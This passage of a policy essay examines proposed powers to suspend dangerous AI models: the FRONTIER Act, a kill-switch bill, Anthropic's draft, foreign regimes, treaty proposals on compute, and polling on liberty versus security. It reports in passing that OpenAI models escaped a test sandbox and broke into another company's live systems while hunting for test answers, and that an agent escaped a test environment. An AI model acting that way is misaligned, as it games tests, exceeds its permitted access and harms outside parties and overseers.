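|---|---|---|
| Trigger | National security, including access by foreign military intelligence | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Duration | 18 days, until Commerce withdrew it | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Burden of proof | No hearing beforehand | On the Secretary, at a hearing within the department |
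| Court review | Very limited | Full review only after a final order |
| Other federal powers | Still available | Barred for the same kind of danger |
| Maximum penalties | 20 years in prison | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

This improves on the June order. The Secretary would have to state the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and show the company the information behind the order. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The Secretary would also have to lift any part of an order that was no longer needed to prevent the danger.

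The bill's main weakness is that no court could review the evidence for a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Commerce could therefore repeat the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5, or impose one more than twice as long, and let the order expire without a judge ever deciding whether it had good reason. A company could still argue in court that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional. The bill also forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, so the Secretary could not keep a model offline indefinitely by repeating such orders. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) also proposes an emergency power, but would make it "subject to prompt judicial review".

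A court could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, a test that gives officials wide latitude. Through a final order and three renewals, one member of the president's cabinet could keep a model offline for 360 days without Congress having to vote. Ackerman's escalator would have required several votes in that time.

The Secretary might also do too little. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice, and Bullock noted that Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. The bill would require licensed outside auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers to report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but they could not make the Secretary act on it.

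### Could a president ignore the statute?

The FRONTIER Act would bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could sue to block an order that broke this rule. In Jackson's terms, a president who bypassed the Act would be acting against the clear will of Congress, which is when presidential power is weakest.

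Exclusivity clauses have failed before. In 1978 Congress declared that its surveillance statutes were the only lawful means of wiretapping Americans for foreign intelligence. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised warrantless wiretaps anyway, and government lawyers argued that a later resolution and the president's constitutional powers allowed them. An exclusivity clause helps most when the people affected know about the order and are willing to sue.

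Officials could also give a different reason. The June letter was about foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary might say that an identical letter had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The bill partly addresses this by covering any action taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a judge could question the official explanation. Informal requests are harder to address. The clause covers any action with the purpose or effect of restricting a model, which might well include a phone call, but a company that wants the government's goodwill will probably not sue over one.

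### Other proposals in Congress

| Proposal | What would justify an order | Who would decide | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Developers must be able to shut models down |
| Senate draft, September | The government judges a model unsafe | The government, with its powers still under discussion | Companies could appeal to a federal court |
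| Anthropic's draft, October | A foreseeable and imminent risk of a harm above set thresholds | A federal court, at Commerce's request | No other agency could suspend a model |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | A serious and immediate danger | The federal government | States could adopt stronger protections |

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful models to maintain the means to slow, suspend or stop them, because a shutdown order is useless if the company does not know how to carry it out. The FRONTIER Act leaves this problem mostly to the companies. Under the Kill Switch Act, developers that failed to maintain these means could be fined up to $2 million a day, and ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the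 director of national intelligence before issuing an order, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. While looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, the models broke into the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the same event would apparently not trigger the new power. Some exclusion is reasonable, because companies would test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown. But it should end when a model leaves the test and enters somebody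 else's computers.

The FRONTIER Act has no such exclusion, and its orders could cover internal use. The Hugging Face case might not meet its threshold, however, because a break-in at one company may cause well under $1 billion in damage. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the act's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests.

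The Senate negotiations may have a better chance than the House bills because they involve the majority leader, John Thune. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and would let the federal government block a release. The SAFE AI Act would let states go further than the federal rules. Its sponsors describe its emergency power only as "targeted" in the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

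State powers matter if federal officials are slow or unwilling to act. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but gives the state no power to order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. It does not clearly stop a state from creating its own shutdown power, since the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. If several states did so, a company might have to obey whichever state was quickest to order a shutdown.

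### Should a court have to agree first?

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have legal authority to block dangerous models, going beyond existing law and the proposals then in Congress. It also called for safeguards against misuse of that authority. Under the company's draft bill, which Politico published in October, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and prove its case before it could block a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and above the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

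Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft had made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which it admitted was not precise enough. The separate disagreement over the requirement to go to court first depends largely on how fast harm could happen. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into a well-secured network in less than a day. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours if the evidence is simple, but may need much longer to work out what a new model can do.

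Suppose, as an invented example, that one warning in ten is correct, and that a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of causing the feared harm each day it stays in use. Switching off a popular model costs its users $50 million a day, and a court takes three days to rule and always decides correctly. If the government has to wait for the court, the delay adds an average risk of about 0.3 per cent per warning. If it can act first, each warning costs users $150 million before the court rules. For a harm of $1 billion, waiting is clearly better because its expected cost is $3 million. Acting first is better only if the harm would exceed about $50 billion.

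On these figures, Anthropic's rule suits the dangers just above its own threshold, and its critics are right about the dangers that worry them most. Congress could write a separate rule for each, requiring a court to decide first in the smaller cases but letting an official act at once against a threat of mass death, subject to a judge's approval within days. American surveillance law works roughly like this. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve a wiretap against a suspected foreign agent without a warrant, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act that keeps courts from reviewing provisional orders.

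### Emergency powers before an emergency

Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials would use emergency powers over AI before there was any emergency. The wording of the FRONTIER Act lends his objection some support. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but allows the harm to be years away. A model that might help somebody build a weapon in three years poses a present risk. A Secretary who disliked a company could probably find a foreseeable risk in any very capable model.

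The bill also barely addresses the harm an order could cause. Auditors weigh a model's benefits against its dangers when they judge a company's ordinary precautions, but the Secretary would not have to do so before issuing an emergency order. The order must be no wider than the danger requires, but it could still do users far more harm than it was meant to prevent.

Supporters of this power can reply, as Sunstein's critics do, that waiting for proof may be fatal. That is a strong argument for letting the government act before harm occurs, but not for leaving the conditions for action vague. Congress could require evidence that the harm was likely within a short period, or that an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, was imminent.

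The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, and it sets no deadline for publishing them. Congress could add a deadline. If officials had to explain before an emergency how they would test a model for dangerous abilities, a court could later check whether they had followed that method. Companies would also know beforehand what might lead to a shutdown, which they did not in June.

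### What an order could not reach

The FRONTIER Act would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below this threshold. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. Anthropic's June proposal would set the threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth as high, but would cover only companies with large AI revenues or research budgets.

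An order also works far better against a model that runs on a company's own servers than against one whose weights anyone can download. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified copies and models trained on a banned model's outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights, including a foreign government, could go on using them.

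The government's own systems are a larger omission. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The exclusion has a practical purpose, because a civilian department could hardly supervise secret military work. But part of the danger described in "AI-Enabled Coups" is that a leader could control AI systems loyal to nobody else. A law that let the executive switch off every company's model but never its own would do nothing about that danger, and might help such a leader disable rivals.

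### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain has some of the world's best government testing of AI, but its AI Security Institute relies largely on developers agreeing to work with it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has found a gap in the government's powers to act in an AI emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the main law that might fill it. It lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can ban activities and requisition property. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

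The limits in the UK's Civil Contingencies Act are stronger than those in the FRONTIER Act, because elected members must vote early. But the UK Act is poorly suited to stopping a model. It requires that an emergency has happened or is about to happen, which might not cover a model that could cause a disaster in the wrong hands. Regulations made under it cannot impose more than three months in prison for disobedience, which might not deter the head of a company worth hundreds of billions of pounds. Governments have also been reluctant to use the Act, and did not use it even for Covid-19. A narrower statute that named the official, the evidence required and the right of appeal would be easier to use and to control.

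The European Union has gone further through ordinary regulation. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to declare an emergency, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. This procedure works better for dangers that develop over weeks than for those that develop overnight.

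Chinese officials already have wide powers over AI companies. Under rules issued in 2023, regulators can order a provider of generative AI to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. That year, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model law under which developers would need a licence for any AI on a "negative list" of sensitive uses. Licensing would let the government stop a dangerous system before release without inventing an emergency power. But Chinese courts rarely restrain the central government, and officials already use AI rules to control political speech. An added power to stop dangerous models would therefore need much stronger limits in China than the powers proposed in Washington, because companies in the United States can sue the government.

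Each of these governments can act only against companies, computers and users within its jurisdiction. A British minister could block access to an American model in Britain, but could not switch off the servers in Virginia that run it.

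## When should a state give up sovereignty for safety?

In 1946 no government could protect its people from atomic bombs by passing laws at home. Only the United States had the bomb, but physicists expected other countries to build one within years. A country that renounced the weapon would be no safer unless its rivals did the same and let others verify that they had.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the US State Department published a plan for international control of atomic energy, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after the officials who led the work. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote much of it. The report rejected a system in which each country would run its own atomic industry and inspectors would check that nobody was building bombs. A plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what the owner intended, and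 rival governments would have a strong incentive to deceive them.

An international authority would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Countries could still do less dangerous work under licence, such as making medical isotopes. Inspection would be much simpler, because any enrichment plant run by a government would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have some warning and plants of their own.

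President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and removed the veto that normally lets each permanent member of the Security Council block enforcement. He thought a ban would be worthless if a violator could veto its own punishment. Dean Acheson, one of the officials behind the original report, thought the change would provoke the Soviet Union and achieve little. Punishing a great power would mean war, and no voting rule could force other countries to fight or prevent them from fighting.

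The Soviet Union proposed that every country first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, with the veto left in place. Much of the dispute was over whether disarmament or international control should come first. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and factories and give up its own research. America's friends had a majority in the United Nations and would probably have had one in the new authority too, so without a veto the Soviet Union could not have protected itself against them. But Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he might not have stopped it on any terms. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went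 no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

### World government or mutual restraint

Hobbes thought states could manage without a common power over them because each protected the work and trade of its own people. Nuclear weapons made this argument less convincing. Bertrand Russell argued that science would bring "vast upheavals and appalling suffering" unless the world met four conditions. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) lists them as a world government with a monopoly of military force, enough economic equality to end envy, a low birth rate everywhere, and room for individual initiative. Russell saw world government as the basis for the other three. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, and admitted that he feared its tyranny but feared another war more.

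Neither of them had a safe way to create a world government. In the late 1940s Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join one, which risked causing the war that a world government was supposed to prevent.

Immanuel Kant considered the idea in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He accepted that a world republic was the rational solution, but he thought states would refuse to join one. He also feared that a world state would become a "soulless despotism", because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that it would then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a league of free republics that kept their own laws and promised not to fight one another. Caplan's worry about a world state with no free neighbours resembles Kant's. But Kant's league could not coerce its members, so it could not stop one of them from building a weapon that threatened the rest.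 For this reason, Bostrom thinks some technologies would require much stronger global governance.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that people are insecure both when nothing restrains their neighbours and when nothing restrains their ruler. He thought that as weapons reach further and destroy more, more states need restraining, but that they can restrain one another without setting up a ruler over them all. His model was the early United States, where the member states gave up the right to make war on each other but kept their own militias, and the constitution divided control of a small federal army between the president and Congress. For nuclear weapons, he favoured arms control that binds every arsenal without giving a world authority a larger arsenal of its own.

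Mutual restraint applies Pettit's idea of non-domination to states, and it avoids the worst danger of a world government. But it is fragile. The American union broke down in 1861, when eleven states tried to leave and the others fought to stop them. Each side must also be able to see what the others are doing, so mutual restraint depends heavily on inspection.

### How much sovereignty existing treaties take

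The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains one of the most intrusive inspection rules that states have accepted. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, public or private, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can cancel the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state can still protect its secrets by covering equipment, negotiating which rooms the inspectors enter, and keeping them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country.

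No member demanded a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, even though members accused each other of cheating. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might lead the accused state to demand one in return. The power to demand inspections may still deter some violations, but nobody has shown that it does.

Nuclear inspections became stricter after inspectors failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had concentrated on the sites and materials that governments declared. It discovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, although part of it was at a site its inspectors had been visiting. In response, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must also report on their uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of key equipment, and must let inspectors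 visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice. But accepting it is voluntary, and Iran, which had applied it provisionally, stopped in 2021.

States can also leave a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Three months is enough warning if the departing country would need years to build a bomb, but not if it first used its membership to build enrichment plants openly and could make enough material for a bomb within weeks. A withdrawal clause is therefore safe only if the notice period plus the time needed to build the weapon is longer than the time others need to respond.

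None of these treaties gives an international body soldiers, taxes or the power to arrest anyone. Inspectors report what they find, and states decide what to do about it. A government gives up some secrecy and the right to own certain things, most of which it did not want, and gains confidence that its neighbours do not have them. This is a good exchange when the forbidden item has few other uses, but a state gives up much more when the item is widely useful, as AI chips are.

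### What constitutions do not allow

A government may sign a treaty that its own constitution prevents it from carrying out fully. For example, American courts generally require officials to get a warrant before they inspect a business without the owner's consent. A judge can issue a warrant for a routine inspection under a general plan, without evidence that the owner has done anything wrong. Officials can inspect a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, without a warrant.

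The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to give inspectors the greatest access it can, but lets it take account of its constitutional duties on searches. The law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty goes further. If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The president can also refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not permit. Requiring a warrant protects the owner and does little harm to the treaty, because a judge can act within the 108 hours that the treaty gives a state to let inspectors in. The presidential refusal is much more damaging, because it lets the government being inspected decide whether the inspection takes place.

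*Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned the same law. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, put irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned her conviction. Six justices read the statute narrowly, holding that Congress had not clearly intended it to cover a local assault that state police could handle. The other three would have limited what Congress can do through treaties. The majority left in place a 1920 decision that lets Congress pass laws to carry out a treaty even when it would otherwise lack the power to pass them. A treaty still cannot take away rights that the constitution guarantees.

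For a treaty on AI, it may matter more who can change the rules later. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce as law a decision that the members of the Montreal Protocol had taken years after the United States joined. One reason was that letting an international body make American law would raise serious constitutional problems. Congress could authorise an American official to adopt each new rule, but the official could then refuse.

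Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set more general limits in its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the European Union wider powers. It approved the treaty but held that Germany may transfer only defined powers, and never the power to decide what further powers the EU should have. For elections to remain meaningful, the German parliament must keep enough say over matters such as criminal law, the use of force, taxing and spending, and education. Parliament must also keep the decision to send soldiers abroad. Only the German people, by adopting a new constitution, could make their country part of a European federal state. In approving the treaty, the court also relied on Germany's right to leave the EU.

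Under these limits, Germany could let foreign inspectors count its chips, because that is a defined power over a narrow subject. It could not join an authority that could expand its own powers without the German parliament's consent, however serious the danger. A country can meet this condition by voting on each expansion, so the condition is less reckless than it may seem to someone who expects a catastrophe.

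### Three proposals for limiting AI

Proposals to control AI by treaty are several years old. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for instance, proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical treaties. The most detailed recent version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. It drafts a full treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) proposed controlling the chips themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits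 on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

| Proposal | What would be monitored | Who would enforce it | What a state would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training runs, chips, chip factories and some research | Member states led by the US and China, by force as a last resort | Large-scale AI training, and a say over later changes to the rules |
| Krueger's "hardwired" pause | Chip factories and existing chips | Governments, above all the US and China | Chips that can train AI |
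| Altman and Brockman's limits | How well models predict text | Nobody named | Nothing yet |

The MIRI treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Some models available in 2025 had already been trained with more. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, under continuous monitoring. A cluster at that limit, running at half its top speed, could perform 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴, so nobody could easily break the ban with unmonitored chips.

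The treaty would also restrict research, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. To prevent this, governments would forbid work on more efficient training and more powerful chips, interview researchers and keep track of their jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Watching them would be far less intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tags, but it would severely restrict people who had done nothing wrong, and in the United States it would raise the free speech question that the *Progressive* case left open.

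If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions", including sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, but normally only after trying sanctions and other peaceful measures. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal and founded the campaign group Evitable, thinks governments should control hardware to avoid having to watch people. He told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that the alternatives were to "let it rip" or to watch everything everyone does with a computer. His *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* called for governments to close the factories that make advanced chips, buy out their owners and pay people to hand over missing chips. He accepted that this might mean surveillance of former industry staff, but not of the general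 public.

His November version is milder. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. People could still use AI, and a stolen chip would not help anyone build a more capable model. But whoever approved the models could decide which AI an entire country may use, and could reject a model for its political answers as easily as for its danger.

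The plan relies on the same kind of bottleneck as nuclear control. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one Dutch company makes all the machines for the most advanced chip printing, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the specialised memory. A secret factory for the best AI chips is not feasible at present. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that finding chips people have already bought is considerably harder.

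Krueger reports an estimate that governments could find and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. If they missed 0.1 per cent, that would leave 10,000 out of every ten million. A government that gathered 10,000 chips as powerful as H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in under three days. The missing chips would more probably be scattered among many owners, and they would wear out within a few years. The estimate would therefore be reassuring if it is right and no single state holds most of the missing chips.

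In OpenAI's proposal, Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The idea had been circulating for some weeks. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes it as a topic at a Berkeley conference in early October. A week before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

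That measure is perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A model as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words has a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicts better has a lower score. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. But it measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it can break into a network. A company could train a model to act more effectively without changing its perplexity, so the model might stay within the limit while becoming more dangerous.

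Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so no state gives up any sovereignty yet. The proposal is still evidence that a leading company would accept limits if its rivals did too. OpenAI said that it had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. But an agreement among rivals to hold back their products could break competition law unless governments approved it, and the companies would probably have little power to stop a rival that refused to join.

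### Cheating and the time to respond

The usual objection to such agreements is that countries might cheat. A country that pauses AI development alone helps its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries pause, each needs to know that the other has done so. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that limits on frontier AI can be verified and independently audited.

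But detecting a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that this time shrinks during a pause, even if everyone complies, because chips keep accumulating. It examines a plan under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, stop development in 2035 when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Suppose, as an invented example, that a secret project would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead at the start of a pause, and that the available computing power doubles each year. If the time needed falls in proportion, the project would need only three months once the pause had lasted two years, and 11 days once it had lasted five. If the other side needs three months to notice and respond, the agreement is safe for only the first two years.

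The MIRI treaty would address this by letting its council limit yearly AI chip production, and Krueger's plan would address it more directly. Altman and Brockman's limits on models would not, because companies could keep buying chips. A cap on what models can do therefore probably also needs a cap on hardware to last for years.

The objection that states would cheat is serious, but it does not apply equally to every technology. A state could hide a small biological laboratory in an ordinary building, whereas a data centre large enough to train a frontier model uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. That difference would disappear if researchers learned to train dangerous models on a few chips or to spread the work over many small sites. An agreement on AI would therefore be easier to verify now than later, but this is a reason to negotiate early only for those who already think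 the danger is real.

### Rule by two powers

The MIRI treaty would give the United States and China the only guaranteed seats on its executive council. Both would have to agree to any challenge inspection, so as written, either could block an inspection of its own sites. This is the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish, and it makes the rule much weaker than the chemical treaty's. The drafters rely on each country's intelligence services to watch the other, and on the threat of sabotage or attack.

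For everyone else, the arrangement would be closer to guardianship. The council could amend the treaty by agreement among its own members, while other members of the treaty could only make recommendations. A technical body could immediately tighten the training limits for 30 days, after which the tighter limits would need the council's approval. Germany could hardly accept amendments that bind it without a vote in its parliament, and the United States would have difficulty treating the technical body's decisions as law. The two powers would restrain each other, as part of Deudney's theory requires, but nobody would restrain them when they acted together.

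Whether a smaller state should accept this depends on what it has to lose. A country with no frontier AI companies would give up training runs it was not going to make, and would gain some protection from other countries' systems. It is already exposed to decisions made in Washington, in Beijing and at a few companies. Scher and colleagues argue that without a treaty, one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. But an earlier MIRI report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), rated the risk of a harmful lock-in as "Mid" both for a global halt and for light regulation like today's. On that rating, a halt would not make lasting tyranny less likely, so the case for it depends on preventing extinction and war.

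A fairer design could keep the American and Chinese inspectors but give other members seats on the council, let any member start an inspection unless a large majority objected, and let a state challenge an attack before independent judges. The great powers might refuse to join on those terms. China is also unlikely to accept a treaty that freezes an American lead, just as the Soviet Union refused to in 1946. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently second, and argues that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. China might sign under that threat, but a country that joined under pressure would have more reason to cheat.

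### Leaving a bad agreement

A state that joins the MIRI treaty could leave with 12 months' notice, four times what the NPT requires. But before leaving, it would have to remove or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and afterwards other countries could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. Leaving would end its membership without restoring the power it had given up. Britain, by contrast, recovered its legislative powers when it left the European Union in 2020.

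The drafters have a good reason to restrict withdrawal from the treaty, since a real right to leave would defeat its purpose if one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. But if the danger is smaller than they think, or the council begins to use its powers for something else, members will have no safe way out. A state should therefore demand much stronger evidence before accepting such a treaty than before accepting ordinary inspections. The drafters say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to justify joining. That is a strong argument if the estimate is roughly right, but the estimate comes largely from surveys and experts' personal judgements, and the treaty could last for decades.

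Ending a pause suddenly is dangerous too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how a developer can catch up quickly after a pause if computing power has kept growing. In its example, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to the paper's measure of accumulated risk during the pause and removes 0.20 afterwards. The same pause would increase the risk if it began after about the thirteenth month, because the models already in use would be more dangerous by then. The result assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If the danger rises faster than that, even an early pause could be harmful. An agreement should therefore specify how development would resume as well as when.

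The MIRI treaty would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years. Because its council acts only by agreement, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force even if every other member wanted them lifted. If the restrictions expired unless both countries renewed them, either could end the protection while the danger remained. A larger council could decide by a two-thirds majority, so that neither country alone could prolong or end the restrictions. But each would have to accept that it could be outvoted on a matter of its own survival, which the Soviet Union refused to do in 1946.

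## On what terms should citizens accept restrictions?

A state can refuse to sign a treaty on AI, but if it signs, its citizens usually cannot opt out of the restrictions that follow. Pollsters often ask people how much freedom they would give up for safety. The answers help to predict which laws could pass, but they do not establish which laws people ought to obey, because a majority can support an unjust law out of fear and people can have a duty to obey a law they dislike.

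### What people say they would accept

Between November 2001 and January 2002, the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans by telephone about the fight against terrorism. According to Michigan State University's press release *Study* (2002), 84 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, but almost 55 per cent were generally unwilling to give the government broader powers at the expense of constitutional protections. Support depended heavily on the measure. Some 77 per cent opposed warrantless searches of suspected terrorists, and 66 per cent opposed monitoring phone calls and emails. But 54 per cent supported a national identity card, and 60 per cent thought schoolteachers should have no right to criticise anti-terrorism policy in class.

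Support for restrictions also depends on how and when the question is asked. Gallup reported that 78 per cent of people in spring 2002 were willing to surrender "certain freedoms". But when Gallup asked about violating "basic civil liberties" to prevent terrorism, support was 47 per cent in January 2002 and fell to 33 per cent by September. It was about 25 per cent in a poll taken after Osama bin Laden's death in 2011, according to Newser's *One in Four Would Trade Rights for Security*.

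Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, found that people supported civil liberties less when they felt more threatened, but that those who distrusted the government were less willing to trade civil liberties for security. Davis later estimated that people who felt threatened and always trusted the federal government would choose the civil liberties answer slightly less than half the time, compared with about 70 per cent for people who felt no threat and never trusted the government. It makes sense to give more power to officials who deserve trust, but people can misjudge them, and someone else may hold the power after the next election.

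The best evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic comes from *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), which is based on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77 per cent of people agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during such a crisis to protect the health of society. The figure ranged from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China. In China, the researchers left out some questions about democracy because they were too sensitive.

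In the seven countries that Alsan and colleagues surveyed in more depth, the poorest quarter of respondents were 14 percentage points less willing to give up rights than the richest quarter. In the United States, Black respondents were 8 points less willing than white ones. Alsan and colleagues suggest that this is because Black Americans fought a long struggle for their rights and have few other ways to gain political power. High average willingness can therefore hide opposition among people who have most reason to fear how officials will use a new power.

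As the first wave of the pandemic passed, willingness to give up rights fell by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation between late March and mid-June 2020, which would be about 8 percentage points from a starting level of 77 per cent. Worry about health fell too. To test whether such worry affects people's answers, Alsan and colleagues ran an experiment in which they showed half the participants outside China how an epidemic grows and overwhelms hospitals. Each extra standard deviation of worry this caused made people 16 points more willing to sacrifice their rights.

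Information about abuses has the opposite effect. In another experiment, reported in *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues told some of their 8,206 participants in five Western democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those participants became less willing to give up rights and more worried about losing them permanently. A government that shows people only the overwhelmed hospitals can therefore expect more support than one that also explains how officials might misuse its powers.

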